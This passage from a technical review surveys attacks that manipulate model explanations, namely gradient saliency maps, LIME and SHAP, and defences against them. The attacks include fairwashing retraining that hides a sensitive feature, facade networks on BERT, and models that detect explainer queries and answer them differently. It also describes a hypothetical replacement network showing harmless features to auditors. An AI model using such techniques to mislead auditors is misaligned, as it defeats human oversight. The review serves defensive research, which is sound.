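where the sum runs over all rows i. The added term is small when a slight change in the sensitive feature would barely affect the loss on any training row. They set α to 3 and trained for 100 steps.

They tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, using data on income (Adult), German credit applications, bank marketing and reoffending (COMPAS). Their networks had zero to nine hidden layers. The next table gives the results for gender in the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

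| Attribution method | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Rows with gender in top five, before | Rows with gender in top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0.0 |

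The effect carried over to unseen test rows. The SHAP scores came from an approximation that averages gradients, so LIME is the only method here that does not use gradients. Gender kept the most importance under LIME, although the drop was still large.

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. It was 2 to 3 percentage points on test data for Adult, bank marketing and COMPAS, and 4 to 6 for German credit. But retraining changed a much larger share of individual predictions: about 7% for bank marketing, 10% for Adult, and 16% to 19% for German credit and COMPAS. An auditor with a copy of the original model's decisions would easily see the difference.

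Dimanov and colleagues computed six standard fairness measures, such as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and found no consistent change after retraining, with some models becoming more unfair and others less. In an earlier workshop version, they reported that networks with up to five hidden layers became consistently more unfair, while results for deeper ones were mixed.

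A model can also be unfair without using the sensitive feature at all. Suppose the sensitive feature is age and a model uses only one other feature. Its single mistake is to reject the one young applicant, who deserved to be accepted. It accepts both of the older applicants who deserved it. Age has no influence on the output, so an attribution of zero is correct, yet the acceptance rate among deserving applicants is 0% for the young and 100% for the old.

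Dimanov and colleagues believe the retrained networks still used the sensitive feature, because these networks were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant. A network can still use a feature when its training penalizes the slope with respect to that feature. For example, if gender g is coded as 0 or 1, the function 3g² − 2g³ has a slope of zero at both values but rises from 0 to 1 between them. The gradient attribution is therefore zero for everybody, even though switching a person's gender switches the output between 0 and 1.

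However, a hidden step like this should normally show up in LIME, because LIME compares predictions at different values of the feature. It should also show up in integrated gradients if the path crosses the step. Gender fell in both of those rankings too, so the networks probably came to depend on it at least somewhat less.

Dimanov and colleagues also plotted partial dependence plots (PDPs) for the sensitive features before and after the attack and found that they could differ considerably, although the penalty does not include them. The slope of a PDP at a value z is the average of ∂f/∂x_j over all rows, with feature j set to z in each. The penalty flattens the loss at each row's own value of the feature but does not directly control the slope at the values the PDP substitutes. Later attacks targeted the PDP directly.

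### Changing the model where there are no data

Heo and Dimanov showed by experiment that retraining can alter attributions with little loss of accuracy. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible. Training fixes a model's output only on inputs that resemble the real data. An input gradient also measures how the output would change if the input varied in ways that real data never do, and a developer can set those slopes freely.

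Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted to a probability. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, income lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The model discriminates against women, and its gradient shows this.

The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every applicant, then,

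0.4 × income − taxes = 0.

The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing any decision. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times the expression.

| Feature | Original weight | Share of total | New weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| Income | 0.1 | 10% | 400.1 | 28.6% |
| Taxes | 0 | 0% | −1,000 | 71.4% |

For a woman who has an income of 0.5 and pays 0.2 in taxes, the original score is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, and the new score is −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. The weight on gender has not changed, but it now looks negligible beside the huge weights on income and taxes, whose effects always cancel.

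The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so this manipulation doesn't depend on the curvature that the image attacks exploited. But the factor of 1,000 makes the model fragile. If the bank recorded the woman's taxes as 0.201 instead of 0.200, the score would drop by 1 and the predicted chance of repayment would fall from 30% to 14%. If the bank multiplied by 10 instead, gender's share would be 6%, and the same error would lower the score by only 0.01.

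The general theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface S with d dimensions, inside an input space with D dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. For photographs this is a common assumption, because almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. The theorem also assumes that the model's gradients are bounded, and it rescales all attribution scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For any model g and any target attribution t, there is then another model g̃ such that

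g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) · ‖h(x) − t(x)‖² ≤ d/D for every x on S,

where h(x) is the attribution of g̃. Because the two models agree everywhere on S, they have the same training, validation and test error.

To prove it, Anders and colleagues choose coordinates so that the first d run along the surface and the rest lead away from it. They then add to g a function that is zero on the surface but has any slopes they choose in the directions leading away. The new attribution matches the target exactly in those D − d coordinates. The error in each of the other d coordinates is at most 1, which gives the limit d/D.

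The proof covers the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and one version of LRP. It does not cover integrated gradients, whose path from the baseline usually leaves the surface. It also proves only that a suitable function exists, not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it. The limit can also be loose. For clothing images of 28 × 28 pixels, Anders and colleagues estimate that the surface has about 30 dimensions, so d/D is about 0.04. A target that gives a tenth of the pixels the maximum score differs from a blank map by only 0.025 on this measure, so even a blank map would fall within the limit.

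Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, using a loss that kept the outputs close to the original network's and moved every attribution map towards a picture of the number 42. The maps for test images closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single manipulated network showed the 42 under the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients. The paper's main text gives the change in accuracy as about 0.2%, which fits the digits and clothing, but the appendix shows that CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by up to about one point, from 92.5% to 91.5%.

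### Keeping only the directions that the data take

Anders and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from the theorem. If the manipulation lies in directions the data never take, the auditor can remove those directions by projecting the attribution onto the surface's tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at the input being explained. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

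In the bank example, the original and the manipulated weights both project to 0.900 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. Gender is again by far the largest. However, the projection gives taxes some credit because they vary with income, even though the original model did not use taxes at all.

Nobody knows the surface exactly for real data, so Anders and colleagues had to estimate it. For images of digits and clothing, they fitted a flat space through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too different from each other for this, so the team trained autoencoders (networks that compress images and reconstruct them) and derived the directions from these. The calculation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the team expects larger images, such as ImageNet's, to be even harder.

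Projection largely restored agreement between the original and manipulated networks' maps. When Anders and colleagues then tried to manipulate the projected maps directly, they were considerably less successful, even after more than doubling the weight on the attack loss. The auditor still needs realistic data from a source other than the developer, who could otherwise influence which directions count as real.

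### Language models

The argument should apply strongly to text. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. Because the number of tokens is finite, real sentences occupy isolated points in the input space, and a small step in any direction leads away from the data.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, tested the idea on BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying film reviews. They trained a second, smaller network, the "facade", to produce equal outputs for every class, so that it would contribute nothing to the decision, and to have large gradients on chosen words. This training requires second derivatives, as in the image experiments. They then merged the two networks layer by layer and added their outputs. The merged model gave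 the same answer as the original for 99% of film reviews.

In one version, the facade put its gradient on the first word of the text, whatever that word was. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score in the film reviews.

| Attribution method | Original model | Merged model | Merged model, after first shrinking BERT's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
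| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

SmoothGrad offered no real protection here, although Heo and colleagues had found it hard to fool on images. The attack mostly failed against integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues point out that this method gives equal attributions to any two models that agree on all possible inputs, and the merged model comes close to agreeing with BERT even on inputs that are not real sentences. Anders and colleagues' networks had to agree with the originals only on realistic images, which may explain why integrated gradients failed there.

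Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell biographies of surgeons from those of physicians, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians so that it would rely on gender. After they added the facade, the first word had the highest gradient score in 97% of biographies, up from 6%.

Researchers still use these methods on newer language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes applying integrated gradients to two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models to find which parts of a prompt lead a model to judge that it is being evaluated. Training can also change text attributions for legitimate purposes. In *ToxiTrace* (2026), a method for detecting toxic Chinese text, training shifted the saliency maps of a BERT-like classifier towards the toxic words.

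Neither result tests whether a developer could mislead an auditor of a large modern model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer, but they changed the text, not the models' weights. They studied five open model families, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, through replacement networks, which are separate networks trained to imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after fell to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, where 1 means no change. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Some of this instability comes from the language models themselves. In the GPT-2 experiments, a single synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time.

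A dishonest developer could also retrain a replacement network, leaving the language model's own weights and predictions unchanged. Ladner and Althoff describe a hypothetical extreme in which the replacement network activates the same harmless-looking features for every input. The interpretation would then stay the same when the input is paraphrased.

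## Training networks to keep their attributions stable

Smoothing a saliency map after training makes it harder to manipulate but less accurate. A developer can instead train the network so that its gradient changes slowly between nearby images. This does not change the attribution formula, so integrated gradients keeps all its usual properties, as *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* points out.

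Most of these defences add a penalty to the training loss, as the retraining attacks did. Here the penalty is high when a small change to the input would change the attribution.

### Penalising changes in integrated gradients

*Robust Attribution Regularization* builds its penalty from integrated gradients. For each training image x, the software searches for a nearby image x′. It then computes integrated gradients of the prediction loss along the straight line from x to x′. The version called IG-NORM minimises

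prediction loss at x + λ · max over x′ of Σ |IG_i(x, x′)|,

where no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε.

The absolute values stop opposite changes from cancelling out. Suppose that, between x and x′, one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3. The loss stays the same, so the plain sum is 0, but the sum of absolute values is 6. With the plain sum and λ set to 1, the formula becomes adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a network on images altered to raise its loss. Adversarial training therefore gives some control over attributions, but it misses changes that cancel out. In a one-layer model such as logistic regression, the two formulas give the same result, so adversarial training is enough.

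A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the two ideas by minimising the largest value of (loss at x′) + β · Σ |IG_i(x, x′)|.

The paper tested both versions on handwritten digits, clothing images, traffic signs and flowers, using the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues against integrated gradients. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on unaltered test images, and the second is the share of the top 100 features (top 1,000 for flowers) that stayed at the top after the attack.

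| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% / 46.6% | 98.4% / 62.6% | 98.7% / 71.4% | 98.3% / 72.5% |
| Clothing | 90.9% / 39.0% | 85.7% / 46.1% | 85.1% / 59.2% | 85.4% / 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% / 54.2% | 97.6% / 68.9% | 97.0% / 74.8% | 95.7% / 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% / 8.1% | 83.8% / 55.9% | 85.3% / 64.7% | 82.4% / 66.3% |

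Both versions beat adversarial training on every dataset, although for flowers adversarial training alone achieved most of the gain. The error rate for clothing rose from about 9% to 15%, so the paper understates the loss of accuracy there by calling it very small. The flower test set has only 136 images, so the differences in accuracy there amount to a few images. The attack used the same limit ε as the training, so the results don't show how the networks would respond to larger changes.

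The method takes a lot of computation. For each digit, the search for x′ takes 40 steps, and each step approximates integrated gradients from 10 points along the line. The weight update then uses 50 points, and the software has to differentiate all of these gradients again. Training on digits and clothing also took 100,000 steps instead of 25,000.

Even then, training did not fully succeed. On digits, the prediction loss ended at about 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20, and deeper networks trained less stably. Increasing λ did not help, because training failed to converge when λ was too high.

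### Penalising curvature

Searching for the worst nearby image is the expensive part, and a developer can avoid it by penalising curvature at the training image itself. If the input moves a short distance δ, the gradient changes by at most about δ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* adds this eigenvalue to the loss:

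prediction loss + β · s · (largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian),

where s is a scaling factor and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This works even for a ReLU network, whose raw scores have a Hessian of zero within each linear region. The loss still curves, because it depends on probabilities, and the step that turns scores into probabilities is curved. If p is the list of class probabilities and W holds the input gradient of each class's score, the loss's Hessian is approximately

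W (diag(p) − p pᵀ) Wᵀ.

For CIFAR-10 images, this matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but its largest eigenvalue is easy to compute because it equals that of a 10 × 10 matrix with one row for each class.

The formula treats the network as exactly linear around the image, so it ignores the borders between linear regions, where a ReLU network's gradient jumps. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two gradients. The penalty is therefore about 25 times smaller when the network is 99% confident than when it is undecided, even if the gradients are the same. A network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident or by shrinking its gradients, but neither directly removes the jumps.

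The penalty nevertheless helped against real attacks on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The tests used 500 images and two attacks, the top-k attack and the 2019 attack that steers a map towards a chosen picture. The table gives the change in the map's direction, added up over attacks that could move each pixel by 2 to 16 brightness levels, so lower scores are better. An ordinary network scored 0.70 and 0.72 for the gradient map, and 0.60 and 0.61 for integrated gradients.

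| Training | Gradient map, top-k / chosen picture | Integrated gradients, top-k / chosen picture | Hours per pass through the data | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.18 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.29 | 0.24 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.44 | 49.5% |

IG-NORM has by far the most stable maps, but the network misclassifies half of its training images. Its original paper reported much smaller losses of accuracy on other datasets. The later paper found that the method was sensitive to the random initial weights, and used the best of several runs. Stability means little without accuracy, since a network that gave every image the same output would have a perfectly stable gradient of zero.

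Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the whole Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue. They minimise

prediction loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the training images and ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the Hessian's entries. This penalty counts moderate curvature in many directions as well as sharp curvature in one. A Hessian with eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0 scores 9, while one with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2 scores 12, although its largest eigenvalue is smaller.

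Computing ‖H‖² exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. For this reason, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which compares several such penalties, used the exact version only on three tabular datasets. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate ‖H‖² by drawing a random vector v from a normal distribution and computing the squared length of Hv, which needs only two backward passes. The expected value of this estimate is exactly ‖H‖². For f = x1·x2, the Hessian's entries are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ‖H‖² is 2, and Hv is (v2, v1), whose squared length also averages 2.

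They justify the penalty with a bound. If ‖H‖ never exceeds H* along a path of length d from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most H* · d. Unlike the group's 2019 bound, this one applies even when the two images have different outputs. But the penalty lowers curvature only at the training images, while the bound depends on curvature along the whole path.

The same paper shows that the Hessian has an upper limit that depends on the weights and the activation function. This supports two further defences: weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and training with softplus from the start. In a three-layer softplus network with β = 1 and weights of norm 10 in each layer, the formula gives a limit of 277,500. Halving all the weights reduces the limit to about 4,800, which is still far too high to rule out an attack.

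Dombrowski and colleagues tested the defences on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with networks that reached up to 88% accuracy. Each defence kept the maps more similar to the originals, and combining all three worked best. But the main tests added random noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to 6 brightness levels, rather than searching for the change that would alter the maps most. Attacks disturb maps much more than noise of the same size does, so these results are weak evidence of how well the defences would resist a determined attacker.

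### Comparing directions instead of distances

Software usually rescales a saliency map before displaying it, so multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change what the viewer sees. Squared distance still counts this as a change. Suppose a two-pixel image has the gradient (2, 1), and compare two possible changes to it.

| New gradient | Displayed map, before → after | Squared distance | Cosine distance |
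|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (0.67, 0.33) → (0.67, 0.33) | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (0.67, 0.33) → (0.33, 0.67) | 2 | 0.2 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is correctly zero for the invisible change, whereas squared distance is larger for that change than for the visible one.

Using squared distance as a training penalty causes a further problem. If training makes all the gradients 100 times smaller, the change from (0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02) has a squared distance of only 0.0002, but the displayed map still flips. The eigenvalue and Hessian penalties have the same weakness, because dividing a network's raw scores by 100 lowers both penalties without changing any rescaled gradient map. A penalty of the form

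prediction loss + λ · max over x′ of (1 − cos(∇f(x), ∇f(x′)))

closes this loophole. Its drawback is that the direction of a gradient close to zero is nearly arbitrary, so the penalty can be large where the network barely responds to the input at all. Combining it with a squared-distance term would limit both problems.

The CIFAR-10 table above already measures direction, so the eigenvalue penalty must have done more than shrink the gradients.

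### Averaging several attribution methods

A developer who doesn't want to retrain can show the average of several attribution maps. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining methods often made explanations more robust to altered inputs. If an attack changes only one of three maps, and each map has nonnegative scores that sum to one, the scores in the average change by at most 2/3 in total, compared with 2 for a single map.

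An attacker who knows about the averaging can target the average directly, by minimising

‖(g1(x′) + g2(x′) + g3(x′))/3 − t‖²

plus the usual term that keeps the output constant. Automatic differentiation handles this as easily as it handles a single map, at roughly the combined cost of attacking all three. The individual maps don't even have to resemble the target t. If t is (0.5, 0.5), the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to it exactly.

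The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to find one alteration that changes several maps at once. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* suggests that this is often easy for ordinary networks. On 200 ImageNet photographs, alterations designed only to change the gradient map also changed the integrated-gradients map substantially. They had less effect on SmoothGrad and on a similar method that averages gradients over points spread evenly around the image. An average of heavily smoothed maps should therefore resist manipulation better than an average of the gradient and integrated-gradients maps, but it would also have the inaccuracies of smoothing.

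Averaging also hides any disagreement between the methods, which could otherwise alert an auditor to a retrained network.

### Guaranteed limits

A network whose attributions stay stable under known attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a stated size can move the attribution beyond a stated limit.

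Interval arithmetic can provide a certificate by replacing each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. In the two-input network that returns the larger of x1 and x2, with its ReLU replaced by softplus, the gradient score of x1 depends only on the difference x1 − x2. If each input can move by up to 0.01 from (1.01, 1.00), this difference lies between −0.01 and 0.03, which determines the range of the score.

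| Activation | Guaranteed range for the score of x1 |
|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.475 to 0.574 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.269 to 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0 to 1 |

The guarantee for β = 10 is useful and covers every attack within the allowed change. The ReLU range rules out nothing, because the inputs can cross the border where the gradient jumps. At (2, 1), far from the border, the same calculation guarantees that the ReLU network's score is exactly 1.

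Large networks are harder to certify because interval arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently. If x1 lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x1 − x1 a range of −1 to 1, even though the answer is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the final range can be far wider than the true one. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* noted in 2020 that provable defences against ordinary adversarial examples did not scale to large models, and a certificate for gradients also has to cover the backward pass.

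For a network of any size, a SmoothGrad map changes by at most 2F/σ² times the length of the change in the input, where F is a limit on the output's absolute value and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound is weak for realistic attacks. With F = 1, pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 200. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 8 brightness levels gives an input change of length 12, so the bound on the map's change is about 2,400. The smoothed gradient itself can't be longer than about 8, so the bound is uninformative for a change of this size.

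### Stability from a large learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that developers may not need a penalty. They claim that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, produces stable attributions if the learning rate is large enough. The learning rate η is the number that multiplies the gradient in each update.

A large learning rate keeps training from settling at minima where the loss is sharply curved in the weights. If the loss near a minimum is ½a·w² for a single weight w, where a is the curvature, each gradient descent update with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηa). This shrinks w only if a is less than 2/η. With η = 0.005, training can settle where the curvature is below 400, but with η = 0.5 it can settle only where the curvature is below 4.

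A network's sensitivity to its weights is related to its sensitivity to its inputs. For the single unit f = v·ReLU(w·x), with w·x positive, the gradient with respect to w is v·x and the gradient with respect to x is v·w. The size of the second gradient is ‖w‖/‖x‖ times the size of the first, so making the network less sensitive to its weights also makes it less sensitive to its inputs, unless w grows or x shrinks. For deeper networks, earlier work proved a similar relationship in the form of an inequality, with a factor c(x) that depends on the sizes of the weights and of each layer's activity.

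Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude from these steps that a larger learning rate gives lower input curvature on average. They assume that training is close to convergence and that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The argument does not cover adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

The proof also has a gap. It uses the formula (2/η − slack)/c(x) for the input curvature, where the slack is how far the curvature falls below its limit, and includes the claim that the slack decreases as η increases. A smaller slack raises the input curvature, which works against the conclusion. For example, if c(x) is 1 and the slack is 398 for η = 0.005 and 1 for η = 0.5, the input curvature is 2 with the small learning rate and 3 with the large one. The paper reports that curvature in the weights closely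 follows 2/η in practice, which would make part of the slack small, but most of the support for the conclusion has to come from the experiments.

The experiments used two image classifiers trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet: ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks targeted the gradient maps of 500 images. Sensitivity is the distance between the original and attacked maps after rescaling both to length one, minus a small penalty for changing the output. Because of the rescaling, the distance measures a change in the map's direction, as cosine distance does.

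| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations throughout training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

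For ResNet50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the typical angle between the two maps from about 36 degrees to 6, and accuracy improved. The input-gradient penalty did equally well but made training much slower. The transformer's final layer became unstable at a high learning rate, so its rate was raised less than the rest of the network's.

The last row of the table is relevant to the softplus defence, which uses the smoothed network only to compute the map. With β = 1, the smoothed ResNet50's maps were stable, but they described a network that classified images no better than chance.

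There are several reasons for caution about the main result. The small learning rate is a weak baseline, since a developer who tuned the network for accuracy would already have chosen a larger one. Mehrpanah and colleagues also kept the small rate for all competing methods, because several failed to train at higher rates. They also did not test IG-NORM or the eigenvalue and Hessian penalties.

The attack may also have been too weak. In a separate test, random noise changed the maps of the large-learning-rate ResNet50 by 0.15, more than the 0.10 the attack achieved. A search for the worst change should do at least as well as noise of the same size. The attack took ten steps of 0.01 within an allowed radius of 1, so it may have searched only a small part of that region. It disturbed the small-learning-rate network far more than noise did (0.61 against 0.23), so the improvement is probably real,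 but 0.10 is unlikely to be the worst case.

Results on smaller images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of ResNet18's gradient map from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18, and integrated gradients became slightly more sensitive (from 0.11 to 0.14). On STL10, which has few training images, a small transformer's plain gradient maps barely improved, and its integrated gradients and Grad-CAM maps got worse.

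A large learning rate can also harm explanations based on attention, the weights that a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of the input. In standard transformers these weights sum to one, and a high learning rate concentrates them on fewer parts. Concentrated weights can change more when attention shifts. For example, a shift from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) has length 1.41, while a shift from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) has length 0.28. On Imagenette, the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

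Removing the rule that the attention weights sum to one reversed this effect, and a large learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. But this worked with only one of the activation functions tried, and developers who change the attention mechanism cannot reuse existing models' weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the full ImageNet dataset and pretrained transformers to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the approach helps with the networks most developers start from.

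### Stable explanations from a dishonest developer

All of these defences assume that the developer wants the explanation to be accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues state that their defences protect against altered inputs, and they treat altered models as a separate problem. *Robust Attribution Regularization* also acknowledges that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

A dishonest developer controls the training loss, so they can make a misleading explanation stable. Heo and colleagues trained a network to highlight the image's frame. If such a network produced the same map for every image, no outsider could change the map, and the network would score perfectly on every stability measure used here. Interval arithmetic could even certify that the map is stable.

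Some of the tools for stabilizing attributions are nearly the same as those for manipulating them. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested an input-gradient penalty that reduces the network's sensitivity to every input. Dimanov and colleagues used a similar penalty on a single input, such as gender, to make it look unimportant. An auditor therefore can't treat a stable attribution as evidence that the developer is honest.

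## Fooling LIME and SHAP through the points they query

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input. Many of those copies don't look like real data, so a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves differently on them. The attack works for any type of model because no step requires a derivative.

### A model that switches between two rules

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a switching model from a biased rule f, a harmless rule ψ, and a detector that classifies each input as real or synthetic. The model's output is

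e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive answers from the harmless rule.

The detector is an ordinary classifier, here a random forest with 100 trees. Slack and colleagues trained it on the original rows, labelled as real, and altered copies, labelled as synthetic. They imitated LIME by adding random noise to every feature, and SHAP by replacing a random subset of each row's features with values from the reference data, which consisted of ten cluster centres (averages of similar rows).

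The experiments used three datasets: COMPAS, with 6,172 Florida defendants labelled by risk of reoffending; Communities and Crime, with 1,994 US communities labelled by rate of violent crime; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only the sensitive feature, race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. The harmless rule used a random feature the researchers added to the data or, for German Credit, the loan rate as a percentage of income. In some runs, the harmless rule combined two random features and predicted 1 when exactly one of them was 1.

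Before the attack, both methods ranked the sensitive feature first, which is correct for a model that uses no other feature. The table shows how often the attack removed that feature from first place in the test data. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased rule.

| Dataset | LIME, one unrelated feature | SHAP, one unrelated feature | SHAP, two unrelated features | Decisions matching the biased rule |
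|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

Under SHAP, race still ranked first for about 16% of COMPAS defendants when the attack used one unrelated feature, and for 33% when it used two. The models built to fool LIME made the same predictions as the biased rule on every test row. In one COMPAS example, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the random feature from 0 to 0.42.

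These models were so extreme that an auditor who compared outcomes by race or gender would easily have noticed the bias. The attack therefore works only on an auditor who relies on the attributions. The same kind of switching can mislead partial dependence plots, which also query synthetic rows.

### Why LIME was easier to fool than SHAP

LIME's queries are easier to detect than SHAP's because LIME adds noise to every feature, which turns a value of 0 or 1 into something like 0.37, which no real row contains. SHAP keeps some of the row's actual values, and a copy that keeps nearly all of them can look real.

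The detector for SHAP therefore makes more mistakes, including on real data. On Communities and Crime, 25% of the model's decisions differed from the biased rule. If the random feature was an even coin flip, the harmless rule agreed with the biased one about half the time, so the detector must have mistaken about half of the real communities for synthetic rows. The model used the harmless rule for those communities, so an explanation that left out race was correct for them.

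SHAP's scores must also add up to the actual prediction minus the average prediction over the reference data. Suppose the detector catches every synthetic query, so that only the original row x gets the biased answer. With d features, SHAP then gives each feature

its score under the harmless rule + (f(x) − ψ(x))/d.

The second term arises because the answer switches from ψ to f only when the last missing feature is restored, and each feature is equally likely to be last. With ten features, a biased answer of 1 and a harmless answer of 0, race scores 0.1, the same as every other feature that the harmless rule ignores. If the random feature is 1 in half of the reference rows, it scores −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and ranks first. With two random features, each scores −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, so a few missed queries can make race rank first again.

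LIME has no such constraint. The original row is only one of thousands of points it fits, so the biased answer for that row barely affects the coefficients.

Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's accuracy on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score. This score combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The attack on LIME failed until the score reached about 0.8, then succeeded almost completely. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but it hid race completely only when the detector was very accurate. Changing LIME's settings or SHAP's number of clusters did not prevent the attacks. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

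### Making the synthetic rows look real

If the synthetic rows look real, the detector cannot distinguish them from real ones. But a developer who knows about this defence can retrain the detector, so testing the defence only against the original attack gives weak evidence that it works.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference rows that resemble the person being explained. A reference row at distance D gets the weight

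exp(−D²/σ²),

where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP, while a σ close to zero drives every score to zero.

They retrained two types of detector model on the new queries, and the detectors became much less accurate as σ shrank. They also repeated the COMPAS attack on ten randomly chosen people with σ = 0.5. The unrelated feature received no credit, and race received a larger share of the credit than under ordinary SHAP.

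A small neighbourhood can also shrink the sensitive feature's score. Suppose race is coded 0 or 1, the model's output equals race, and half of the reference rows have each value. For a person with race 1, ordinary SHAP gives race a score of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, rows with the other value get a weight of 0.018, and the score falls to about 0.018. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues divided each score by the total, which shows race's share but does not show how far the score fell.

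Neighbourhood SHAP scores also have a different meaning from ordinary SHAP scores. On a hot day in a bike-rental dataset, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score because warm days generally have more rentals. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative score because, among similarly hot days, rentals fell slightly as the temperature rose.

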